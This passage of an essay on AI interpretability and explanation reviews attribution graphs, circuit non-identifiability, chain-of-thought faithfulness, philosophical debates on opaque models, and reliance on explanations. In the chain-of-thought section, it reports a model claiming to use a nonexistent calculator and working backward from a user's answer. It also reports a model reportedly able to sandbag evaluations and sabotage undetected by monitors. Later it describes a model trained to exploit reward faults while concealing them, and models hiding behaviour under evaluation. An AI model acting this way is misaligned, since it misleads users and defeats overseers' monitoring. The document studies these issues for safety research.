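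The graph describes the replacement model, so its arrows are only hypotheses about the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested such hypotheses on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". The graph for this prompt contained a route from Dallas to Austin through Texas, as well as a direct one. The researchers then made the same kind of swap as in the subtotal experiment, with the state in place of a + b. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

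The researchers also asked the model to write rhyming couplets. Before it began the second line of one couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this figure is their impression, not a measurement. The examples they published come from these successes, and they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

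Some of the failures have known causes. Language models use a process called attention to move information between the words of a text, and the graphs include the results of this process but don't explain them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, "B", to a feature that marks B as the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the step that most needs explaining. On other prompts, most of the activity falls into the correction terms, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found this with a malware request disguised with odd capital letters. A graph also omits features that were inactive because something suppressed them, although their inactivity may be the reason for the output.

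The tests on the original model are also fairly coarse. The team usually changes several features at once, tries the change at different layers, and uses the layer where the effect is largest. Their graphs predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

### Concepts a model could put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic published another way of reading a model's internal state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a set of activations would tend to make the model say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

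J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The derivative measures how much a small change to the activations h_ℓ at one position in the text, t, would change the final layer's activations at the same or a later position, t′. E averages this over all such positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and then applying the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives a ranked list of words.

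When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they suppressed representations of this kind, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. The suppression experiment is better evidence than the lists, because a list gives an activation's average effect over many texts. Its effect in a particular text may differ, so researchers still have to intervene to find out what it did there.

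The lens shows only part of what happens inside the model. It finds only concepts the model can express in one token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the set of representations the lens picks out.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

Researchers who find an algorithm that passes the tests usually describe it as the network's algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one algorithm passes, using networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

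There are several ways to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so an explanation has to specify which one the network uses.

Researchers can first look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers with everything else removed, and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden units. Researchers can also start from an algorithm and use the swap test to search for units that store its variables. The team tried only two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one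 or the other passed with a perfect score.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for the swap test from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four tasks.

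The circuit results are less worrying than they seem because they come from a weak test. Removing the rest of the network shows that a circuit can do the task alone, but not that the intact network relies on it. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that has little effect. And a network can use two routes at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did with Dallas and Austin, so an explanation that gives only one route can be incomplete without being false. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because researchers obtain them by intervening on the whole network, which is the test that causal abstraction was supposed to supply.

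Having several explanations of the same circuit is not always a problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction, so one circuit must have several. At the most detailed level, every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. A driver and a mechanic can also explain why a car stopped in different ways without disagreeing. But Méloux and colleagues held the level of abstraction fixed, and their explanations still place different steps, or the same steps, in different parts of the network.

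They consider several replies to their own result. On a pragmatic view, if an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it doesn't matter that other explanations would work equally well. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same observations. This reply works for predictions within the range people have tested, but it is weaker for predicting what the network will do elsewhere, because two algorithms that agree on every tested swap may differ on the next one.

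Another possibility is to make the tests stricter. The swap test is currently used to check only the units that an explanation mentions, but the full theory of causal abstraction also requires an account of all the others. Researchers would then have to show that any unit left out of an explanation makes no difference. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because simplicity never singled out one explanation in these experiments.

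Large models trained on varied data may also allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that they studied toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why. They trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

### When the map does the computing

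Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, practically any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs that task, with a perfect score on the swap test.

The addition example shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose a layer's activations are different for every input, so that someone who saw them could work out a, b and c. An unrestricted map can then use the activations to identify the input. When researchers swap in a new subtotal, the map finds the answer that the algorithm would give, 12, and converts the swapped values into activations that make the network output 12. The hypothesis passes the test, but the map did the addition, and it could have done so just as easily for the b + c hypothesis.

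The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network performs the task, and that it has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer can produce every possible output. These last two assumptions can fail, but Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to satisfying them.

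They then showed that a computer can find such maps in practice. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names occur. With a sufficiently complex map, it perfectly matched language models, even untrained ones with random weights. It also matched two small trained models that could not do the task, though less closely.

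One reply is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to do much computing. In these experiments, their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody has yet found a variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly and uses in its calculations, although small networks trained for special tasks do have non-linear representations. If that continues to hold, researchers lose little by using only linear maps. But they are then assuming that networks store information linearly, and they can't confirm this with a method that already assumes it. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may do part of the task.

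Another reply is to test the map on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that their complex maps worked on new sentences but failed when the sentences contained names absent from training. A map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have worked for new names too. Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. If the algorithm fits there too, the fit is not evidence of what training produced.

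This objection applies less to the Texas swap than to a trained alignment map. The researchers took the California features from a prompt about Oakland and did not tune them to make the model output "Sacramento". But they did choose how strongly to activate the features, and the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations at the same level of detail.

### Is written reasoning a causal account of the answer?

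Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, since the model uses it as input when generating what comes next. But it doesn't necessarily describe how the model arrived at the answer, or even at the next line of the text.

In one of three cases that Lindsey and colleagues compared in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph showed it calculating the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, although the method could have missed one.

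The third case used the same cosine, which the model had to multiply by 5, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. According to the graph, it got this value by dividing the user's answer by 5, although its written steps derived the answer from the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new number. In the square root case, the written reasoning reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

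Changing the suggestion is enough to show that the written account left out a cause, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Tracing also revealed the division by 5, but not why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues describe the examples as somewhat artificial and had a good idea of what they would find, so these three cases can't show how often written reasoning misleads.

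Companies also use written reasoning for monitoring. A monitor, often another AI model, reads the text for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. This can work even if the text doesn't describe the whole calculation, provided that harmful plans tend to appear in it. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile".

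When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage unnoticed.

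OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that in its other evaluations Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in innocent-looking text, and suggests that evasion may therefore be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That seems plausible for now, because a model that needs to write down its steps has to do so where a monitor can read them.

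The qualification may not last if models need to write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes a word. The experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

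### How much assurance can tracing give?

Some philosophers regard tracing as the right direction for explainable AI. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. They recommend the strategies biologists use to discover how the parts of an organism work together. Iwan Williams and colleagues focus more on the field's concepts, and in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) they call for philosophers to help clarify its assumptions and methods as the research goes on. The argument over 45,000 explanations of six units supports them, since whether having so many is a serious problem depends on what people think an explanation is for.

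Researchers also disagree about how to judge these methods. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to a microscope and think the best way to judge a method is by what it helps researchers discover. Méloux and colleagues think a method also needs criteria that rule out wrong explanations. The first standard suits exploration, where a later experiment can correct a mistaken hypothesis. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model needs something closer to the second.

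Tracing has found things that a model's answers would not have revealed. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had been trained to exploit known faults in the programs that score answers during training, and penalised for mentioning those faults. They found a feature representing the faults that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. In one example, suppressing this feature and related ones cut the chance that the model would add an unrequested rhyme from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. Using the Jacobian lens, researchers also found representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" in models undergoing evaluation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that removing these representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. This could help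 evaluators assess models that recognise tests.

It is much harder to draw a conclusion when tracing finds nothing. Suppose that a model has a probability p of being dangerous, that the method would detect the danger with probability s, and that it never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of danger becomes

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

In a hypothetical case where a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, a clean result from a method that detects a quarter of dangers lowers that chance only to 7.7 per cent. If the method detects 99 per cent of dangers, a clean result lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues likewise warn that their own method could easily miss the part of a calculation that matters for safety, and that finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

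To strengthen that evidence, researchers would need to know s, the probability that a search finds a hidden goal when a model has one. They can estimate s by planting hidden goals in models and asking a team that doesn't know about them to search. But planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training, so the estimate could be too high for the models that worry people most.

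## Can an opaque model help us understand the world?

Scientists who use a predictive model usually want to understand something in the world, such as a disease or the motion of a planet. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the usual obstacle is a lack of evidence that the model's patterns correspond to real causes or dependencies, rather than not knowing how the model reaches its predictions.

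### What scientists can leave unknown

Sullivan begins with factorials. Suppose a climate model needs 7!, which is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. A program can keep a running product and multiply it by each number in turn, or it can define 7! as 7 × 6!, 6! as 6 × 5!, and so on. The two procedures run differently, but a climate scientist can explain a weather pattern without knowing which one her program uses.

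Her next example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent people of different races. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. By the time no coin needs to move, the board is segregated, although each coin would have stayed put with only 30 per cent of its neighbours like itself. The result is the same whether someone moves the coins by hand or runs a program in any language, and nobody has to follow a particular coin's path.

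Schelling's model shows that people's preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation because it describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, whereas a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that does. To get a how-actually explanation from the model, researchers needed evidence that real people move because of such preferences. They found some only many years later, and it was limited. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents. If studies had shown that institutional racism caused all real segregation, Schelling's model would not explain segregation in any actual city, however well people understood its rules.

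Sullivan accepts that a model does little to help people understand the world if they know only its inputs and outputs. But she thinks people know more than that about neural networks. Developers know how they trained and tested the networks, and can use saliency maps to get a rough idea of which features matter.

### Three equally opaque models

Sullivan compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque to show that how much understanding a model provides depends on link uncertainty. In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues trained one of them to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin, and reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already decide whether to take a biopsy largely from a mole's appearance, and extensive research connects appearance with cancer. The model can therefore help explain to a patient why her mole needs a biopsy, at least if she has white skin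 like most of the people in the training images. The mole's appearance cannot explain why she developed melanoma, because it is an effect of the disease.

The second network, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients. Its developers at Mount Sinai in New York used it to predict 78 medical problems in 76,214 patients and reported a 15 per cent improvement in accuracy. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easier. The developers suspected that it did poorly on diabetes because doctors screen for the disease at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested did not help to predict who would develop it. If so, the model relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which do not cause disease. Sullivan concludes that the model provides how-possibly explanations and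 suggests patterns for researchers to investigate in trials or long-term studies.

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski built the third network in 2018 to guess sexual orientation from photographs of white Americans on dating websites. Given five images each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, it identified the gay person 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. These figures are AUCs, not the share of people the model would label correctly. Wang and Kosinski argued that the results supported a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But they also reported that the model used grooming and how people posed, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan adds that much existing research contradicts either the theory or a link between facial features and orientation.

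These cases are good evidence that link uncertainty limits understanding, but they can't show that opacity doesn't limit it too, because they don't vary in opacity. Similarly, an experiment that gave every plant the same amount of water could show that fertiliser affects growth, but not whether water does.

### Does anyone know what function a network computes?

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart made a similar point in a 2022 reply to Sullivan and also rejected the comparison with factorials. Anyone who knows the definition of a factorial can check whether a program computes it correctly, but there is no such definition for recognising handwritten digits. Even at 28 × 28 pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images. People have labelled tens of thousands of these, and nobody can state a rule for the rest. Nobody can summarise the function a trained network computes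 in a form short enough to reason with either, whereas Schelling chose his model's rules himself.

Räz and Beisbart also argue that theorists do not fully understand why networks do well on new data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that networks can memorise training images with shuffled labels. Yet the same kind of network does well on new images when trained on the correct labels. The standard theories of learning could not explain this difference, and later progress has mostly concerned simplified networks. Räz and Beisbart argue that without an explanation, researchers cannot rule out that a network succeeds by using accidental features of the data.

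They conclude that Sullivan's claim depends on what she means by understanding. If a model only has to reveal correlations or suggest what to study next, people can learn from it without understanding it better than they do now. But understanding why something happens requires something close to a correct how-actually explanation, which predictive success does not provide. Some of Sullivan's how-possibly explanations also seem to be about prediction rather than the phenomenon being predicted. Deep Patient, for example, shows how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records.

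Sullivan could answer that relying on accidental features is a form of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that people have to learn about the model to discover this reliance, so understanding the model and reducing link uncertainty are not separate tasks. The third network supports their reply. Sullivan's later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, reports that the network's developers used saliency maps to find that it relied heavily on features such as makeup and hairstyle. By examining the model, they learned that it was largely tracking something other than the shape of people's faces.

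Sullivan is still partly right. If a clinical trial confirms a cause that an opaque model suggested, doctors can understand the disease better without knowing how the model found it. However, the trial then provides most of the explanation. Sullivan thinks a model can still be needed for the explanation after the link is established, as Schelling's model is, but she leaves open whether models in general are temporary tools.

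### Is the model about the data or the world?

Michael Tamir and Elay Shech accept that some details of a model do not matter, such as whether a map is drawn in red or blue ink, but distinguish them from details that affect what the model represents, such as which stations a subway map connects. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, replies that whether a detail matters always depends on what people want to understand. The programming language a model is written in is irrelevant to explaining segregation but may matter to someone studying why a system fails in use. The map must connect the right stations, but a passenger does not need to know how the program worked out the connections.

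Tamir and Shech also suggest that machine-learning models help people understand relationships among features in the data, and that people should not expect causal explanations from them. Sullivan thinks this is sometimes right but too narrow in general, because scientists use relationships in data to understand something else, and a model can prompt an explanation that other evidence then supports. The two sides are close here, since neither expects the model to supply the causal evidence by itself.

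Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan's comparison with Schelling's model is misleading. Schelling invented a mechanism and lacked data to support it, whereas a network fitted to data has plenty of empirical support but no known mechanism. Jensen compares such networks to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining what produces it. This seems to describe Deep Patient better, since its predictions were connected to real patients from the start but it was unclear why the patterns in their records went with disease.

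Another obstacle, in Florian Boge's view, is that neural networks are "doubly opaque", because people do not know how they work or what they have learned (summarised in Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand 2022, *Minds and Machines Special Issue*). Some networks in particle physics appear to have recovered the invariant mass of decayed particles, a quantity physicists calculate from energy and momentum, without receiving it as an input. Physicists could recognise it because they already had the concept. If a network found a new phenomenon by using a property nobody had thought of, physicists might have accurate predictions and no idea what the discovery was.

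### What AlphaFold explains

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists tried for decades to work out the shape from the amino acid sequence. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, produced structures that overlapped with experimentally determined ones by about 90 per cent on average, according to Boge and colleagues.

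A correct structure can help explain many other things, such as why a drug binds to one protein and not another, but not how the protein reached that structure. Boge and colleagues quote the biochemist Greg Bowman, who points out that AlphaFold also leaves open which parts of a folded protein move, how those movements carry signals, and how to design drugs that switch proteins off. The later AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, small molecules and ions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this important because most biological functions depend on such interactions. However, predicting how two molecules fit together does not explain how they came to join.

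AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures using evolutionary information rather than a compact theory of folding. This information comes from comparing a protein with related proteins in other species. When two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they are often in contact in the folded protein. This pattern is evidence about the shape but not a cause of folding, since a protein folds the same way whether or not anyone has sequenced its relatives. In Woodward's terms, researchers can use AlphaFold to answer some what-if questions, such as what shape a different sequence would have, as long as it is accurate for altered sequences. They cannot use it to predict how folding would change at a higher temperature, because temperature is not one of its inputs.

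*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) describes AlphaFold as an oracle that does not directly provide new understanding. The paper's test is whether scientists can learn a principle from the system and apply it in other situations without a full computation. A machine that found the best possible battery material would fail this test if chemists could not apply the principle behind it elsewhere.

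*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes a more favourable view. Physical simulation of protein folding is not feasible for proteins longer than about 50 amino acids, while AlphaFold 2 predicts structures in seconds or minutes with far fewer calculations. The paper proposes that AlphaFold 2 is therefore a "better-reduced" description of folding than the best physical theories, and that better mathematics may one day let people understand it. But AlphaFold 2 may need fewer calculations partly because it predicts only the final structure, whereas a simulation also calculates the movements that lead to it. Needing fewer calculations therefore does not make AlphaFold 2 a better description of the folding process.

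Researchers can also use AlphaFold to find out which amino acids matter. *ExplainableFold* (2023) deletes or substitutes amino acids and looks for small sets of changes that keep or alter the predicted structure. These changes explain AlphaFold's output, but they are still hypotheses about the protein itself, which a biologist can test by making the altered protein in a laboratory.

### A network that predicts orbits

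With planetary orbits, researchers know the correct theory and can check whether a network has found it. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which predicted the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to much else:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F is the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r, and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would move from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's.

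Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable weights to predict each next position. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, so its typical error was less than 1 per cent of the spread in the planets' positions.

They then tested how the network used a small amount of new information. They retrained it separately on each of 100 small datasets and compared its answers for other orbits. In each dataset, the quantity to predict was a weighted sum of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine motion in Newton's theory. If the network had organised what it learned around those quantities, it should have given similar answers for orbits with similar values. It often gave different answers for very similar orbits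 and similar answers for very different ones.

In another test, the researchers gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They also retrained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When the search was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it produced Newton's law every time.

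The comparison may be unfair where the answer depends on a planet's mass. Dividing the force by m₁ gives the planet's acceleration:

a = G m₂ / r²

If a planet is much lighter than its sun, as in these simulations, its path reveals almost nothing about its mass, so even a network that had learned Newton's law might get the size of the force wrong in a new solar system. But a planet's mass stays the same throughout its orbit, and the force on it should still point towards the sun and weaken with the square of the distance. The poor results within our solar system and the formulas that leave out distance are therefore harder to explain by the unknown mass.

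An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why accurate prediction may not require the underlying theory. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves and retrained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same next moves as the real ones. A network trained only to predict the next move can ignore differences in the board that do not affect that move.

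In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure with orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own label, so at first the network treated neighbouring bins as unrelated. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, they could recover the true coordinates from its representation of the bins only roughly (R² = 0.86), and the network needs accurate coordinates to calculate the planet's distance from the sun.

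They therefore trained networks on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to keep small errors from building up. This improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. When a network could use the last 100 positions, its activations contained the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, the forces were almost perfect (0.999) and the ellipse less so. Newton's theory explains why two positions are enough. If Δt is the short time between observations, then approximately

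next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

Restricting a network to two positions favors calculating the acceleration, and so the force, while a network given 100 positions can fit a curve and extend it. The curve-fitting networks predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Developers who selected the most accurate model would therefore have got one that represented the forces less well.

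Liu and colleagues show that transformers can avoid the original failure, but their test was easier. They used one gravitational strength and one time interval, and they looked for forces inside the networks without checking whether the networks could apply them to a new task. Unlike scientists studying an unfamiliar phenomenon, they also knew what quantities to search for and that Newton's law needs only two positions.

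### From predictions to causal hypotheses

McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, argues that this difficulty is general in data with very many variables that stand in for the causes of interest, which is where modern machine learning does best. As in the smoking example, incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation shows that a model has found the right one. He considers large language models especially hazardous when scientists use them to propose mechanisms.

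Machine learning can still help to establish causes if researchers design it for that purpose. Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, agrees with Räz and Beisbart's criticisms of Sullivan but defends two such uses. One is to search data for a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. These searches are unreliable. In a test with known causes, one method found one correct arrow in 54 of 100 runs, drew it backwards in 35, and drew one false arrow in 95.

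The other use is to measure the strength of an effect once researchers have a causal graph. Suppose X is how ill patients are, T is the dose of a drug they receive, and Y is how severe their symptoms are a week later:

T = X + E₂

Y = −T + 3X + E₁

Suppose a patient's dose of a drug is X + E₂ and their symptoms afterward are 3X − dose + E₁, where X is how sick the patient is and X, E₁ and E₂ are independent with variance 1. Each unit of the drug reduces symptoms by one unit, but sicker patients receive more of it, so in the records each extra unit goes with symptoms that are half a unit worse. X is a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Double machine learning removes its influence by using one model to predict the dose from X and another to predict the symptoms from X. The predictions are X and 2X, which leaves E₂ of the dose and E₁ − E₂ of the symptoms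 unexplained. In these remainders, each extra unit of dose goes with one unit less of symptoms, which is the true effect.

Both predictive models can be opaque neural networks, because researchers interpret only the final number. Scientists used this method to study chemicals that disperse oil spills. They estimated that the chemicals increase the number and productivity of the cells that break down oil, and that they increase breakdown in salty water but reduce it in fresher water. The opaque models helped to explain something about the world, but the scientists had to supply the causal graph. The estimate can be wrong if the graph leaves out a confounder, as the pneumonia records left out intensive care.

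Most scientists work with ordinary predictive models, which are not built to find causes. Buijsman suggests using causal abstraction to extract a small causal graph from such a model. Researchers did this with Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, for the task of judging whether a price fell within a given range. Graphs with at most two intermediate variables matched its behaviour in 85 per cent of cases.

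A graph extracted from a predictive model describes the model, and its arrows may not match causal relationships in the world. A graph extracted from a pneumonia model would have an arrow from asthma to a lower risk of death. A model that estimates lung damage from coughing would yield an arrow from coughing to lung damage, although the real influence runs the other way. Some climate models built with machine learning violate the conservation of energy, and any accurate graph of them would too. Buijsman adds that including more variables would not be enough, because a predictive model does not record how its inputs affect one another.

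He therefore treats an extracted graph as a starting point for experiments. The arrow from coughing to lung damage implies that cough medicine would protect the lungs, and a trial could refute this. The graph is useful if it leads researchers to test influences they would not otherwise have considered, even though many of its arrows will turn out to be false.

Sometimes scientists who use an opaque model can get an explanation from another source. Cosmologists use a network called PkANN to reproduce the results of physical simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe, with errors below 1 per cent and much less computing. Helen Meskhidze argues that the network can help explain why our universe has its particular distribution, by identifying the relevant physical values. Buijsman replies that the explanation comes from the physics behind the simulations, and the network only finds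 the values faster. If scientists had only the network, they would not know why those values led to that distribution.

### When the stakes are higher

In her later paper, Sullivan argues that the evidence people need before they accept a model as an explanation depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A simple calculation shows how it can affect the standard of evidence. Suppose a hypothesis has probability p of being true, accepting it wrongly would cost A, and rejecting it wrongly would cost B. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)A < pB, or

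p > A / (A + B)

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a probability above one half is enough to accept it. If wrong acceptance is 19 times worse, the probability has to exceed 95 per cent.

The theory that faces reveal sexual orientation requires strong evidence by this standard. People have used similar claims about faces to justify racism, sexism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination throughout the world. Sullivan thinks that when the stakes are high, researchers need more outside evidence that the pattern in the model exists in the world, and they need to be surer that they have identified the pattern the model uses. She thinks they should use a more reliable way of inspecting the model even if it takes more computing power. This brings her closer to Räz and Beisbart, since she now holds that people sometimes have to know more about how a model works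 before they can use it to explain anything else.

Stakes also affect the choice of data. A study of racial bias in American police stops relied on officers' perception of each driver's race. The researchers thought they might reduce errors by asking the drivers, or by having a third person judge from the driving licence photograph. The data might show bias with one definition of race and not with another, even though the question was the same. If the researchers wrongly found no bias, officials might fail to correct an injustice.

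Someone could object that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. Sullivan's argument also concerns when people should accept an explanation, not whether it is correct. The harm a mistake could cause gives researchers a reason to check whether a network relied on makeup and hairstyles before they announce that it has found evidence about hormones, but it does not change what causes sexual orientation or which features the network used.

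## Do explanations help people rely on a model when they should?

A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to follow it for that patient. Developers often add explanations, hoping they will help her accept good advice and notice bad advice. Researchers have tested this in experiments with thousands of people, and most have found that explanations do little to help people tell good advice from bad.

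### Stated trust and appropriate reliance

Reliance is appropriate when people follow a model where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. This differs from warranted trust, which depends on evidence about the model. Appropriate reliance depends on what people do in each case, so asking them how much they trust the model does not measure it. If a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, anyone who overrules it on the other 20 will be correct on those 20.

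| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 72 | 75 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 + 12 = 84 | 75 + 6 = 81 |

When people are given explanations, they trust the model more and follow it more often. But they follow six more of its wrong answers and only three more of its right ones, so their accuracy falls.

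Much of the research measures only trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (the correlation squared). The paper calls this result both "moderate" and "weak", but it is weak on the paper's own scale, where moderate correlations start at 0.3. About 78 per cent of the variation between the studies' results was beyond what chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular system. Sixty of the studies used questionnaires, and generative AI was not the focus.

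Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations work. Rudin and colleagues, quoted by Atf and Lewis, point out that a readable model may also cause distrust, because people can see whether they should trust it. Good explanations should raise trust in good models and lower it in bad ones, and an average over both kinds could hide this.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

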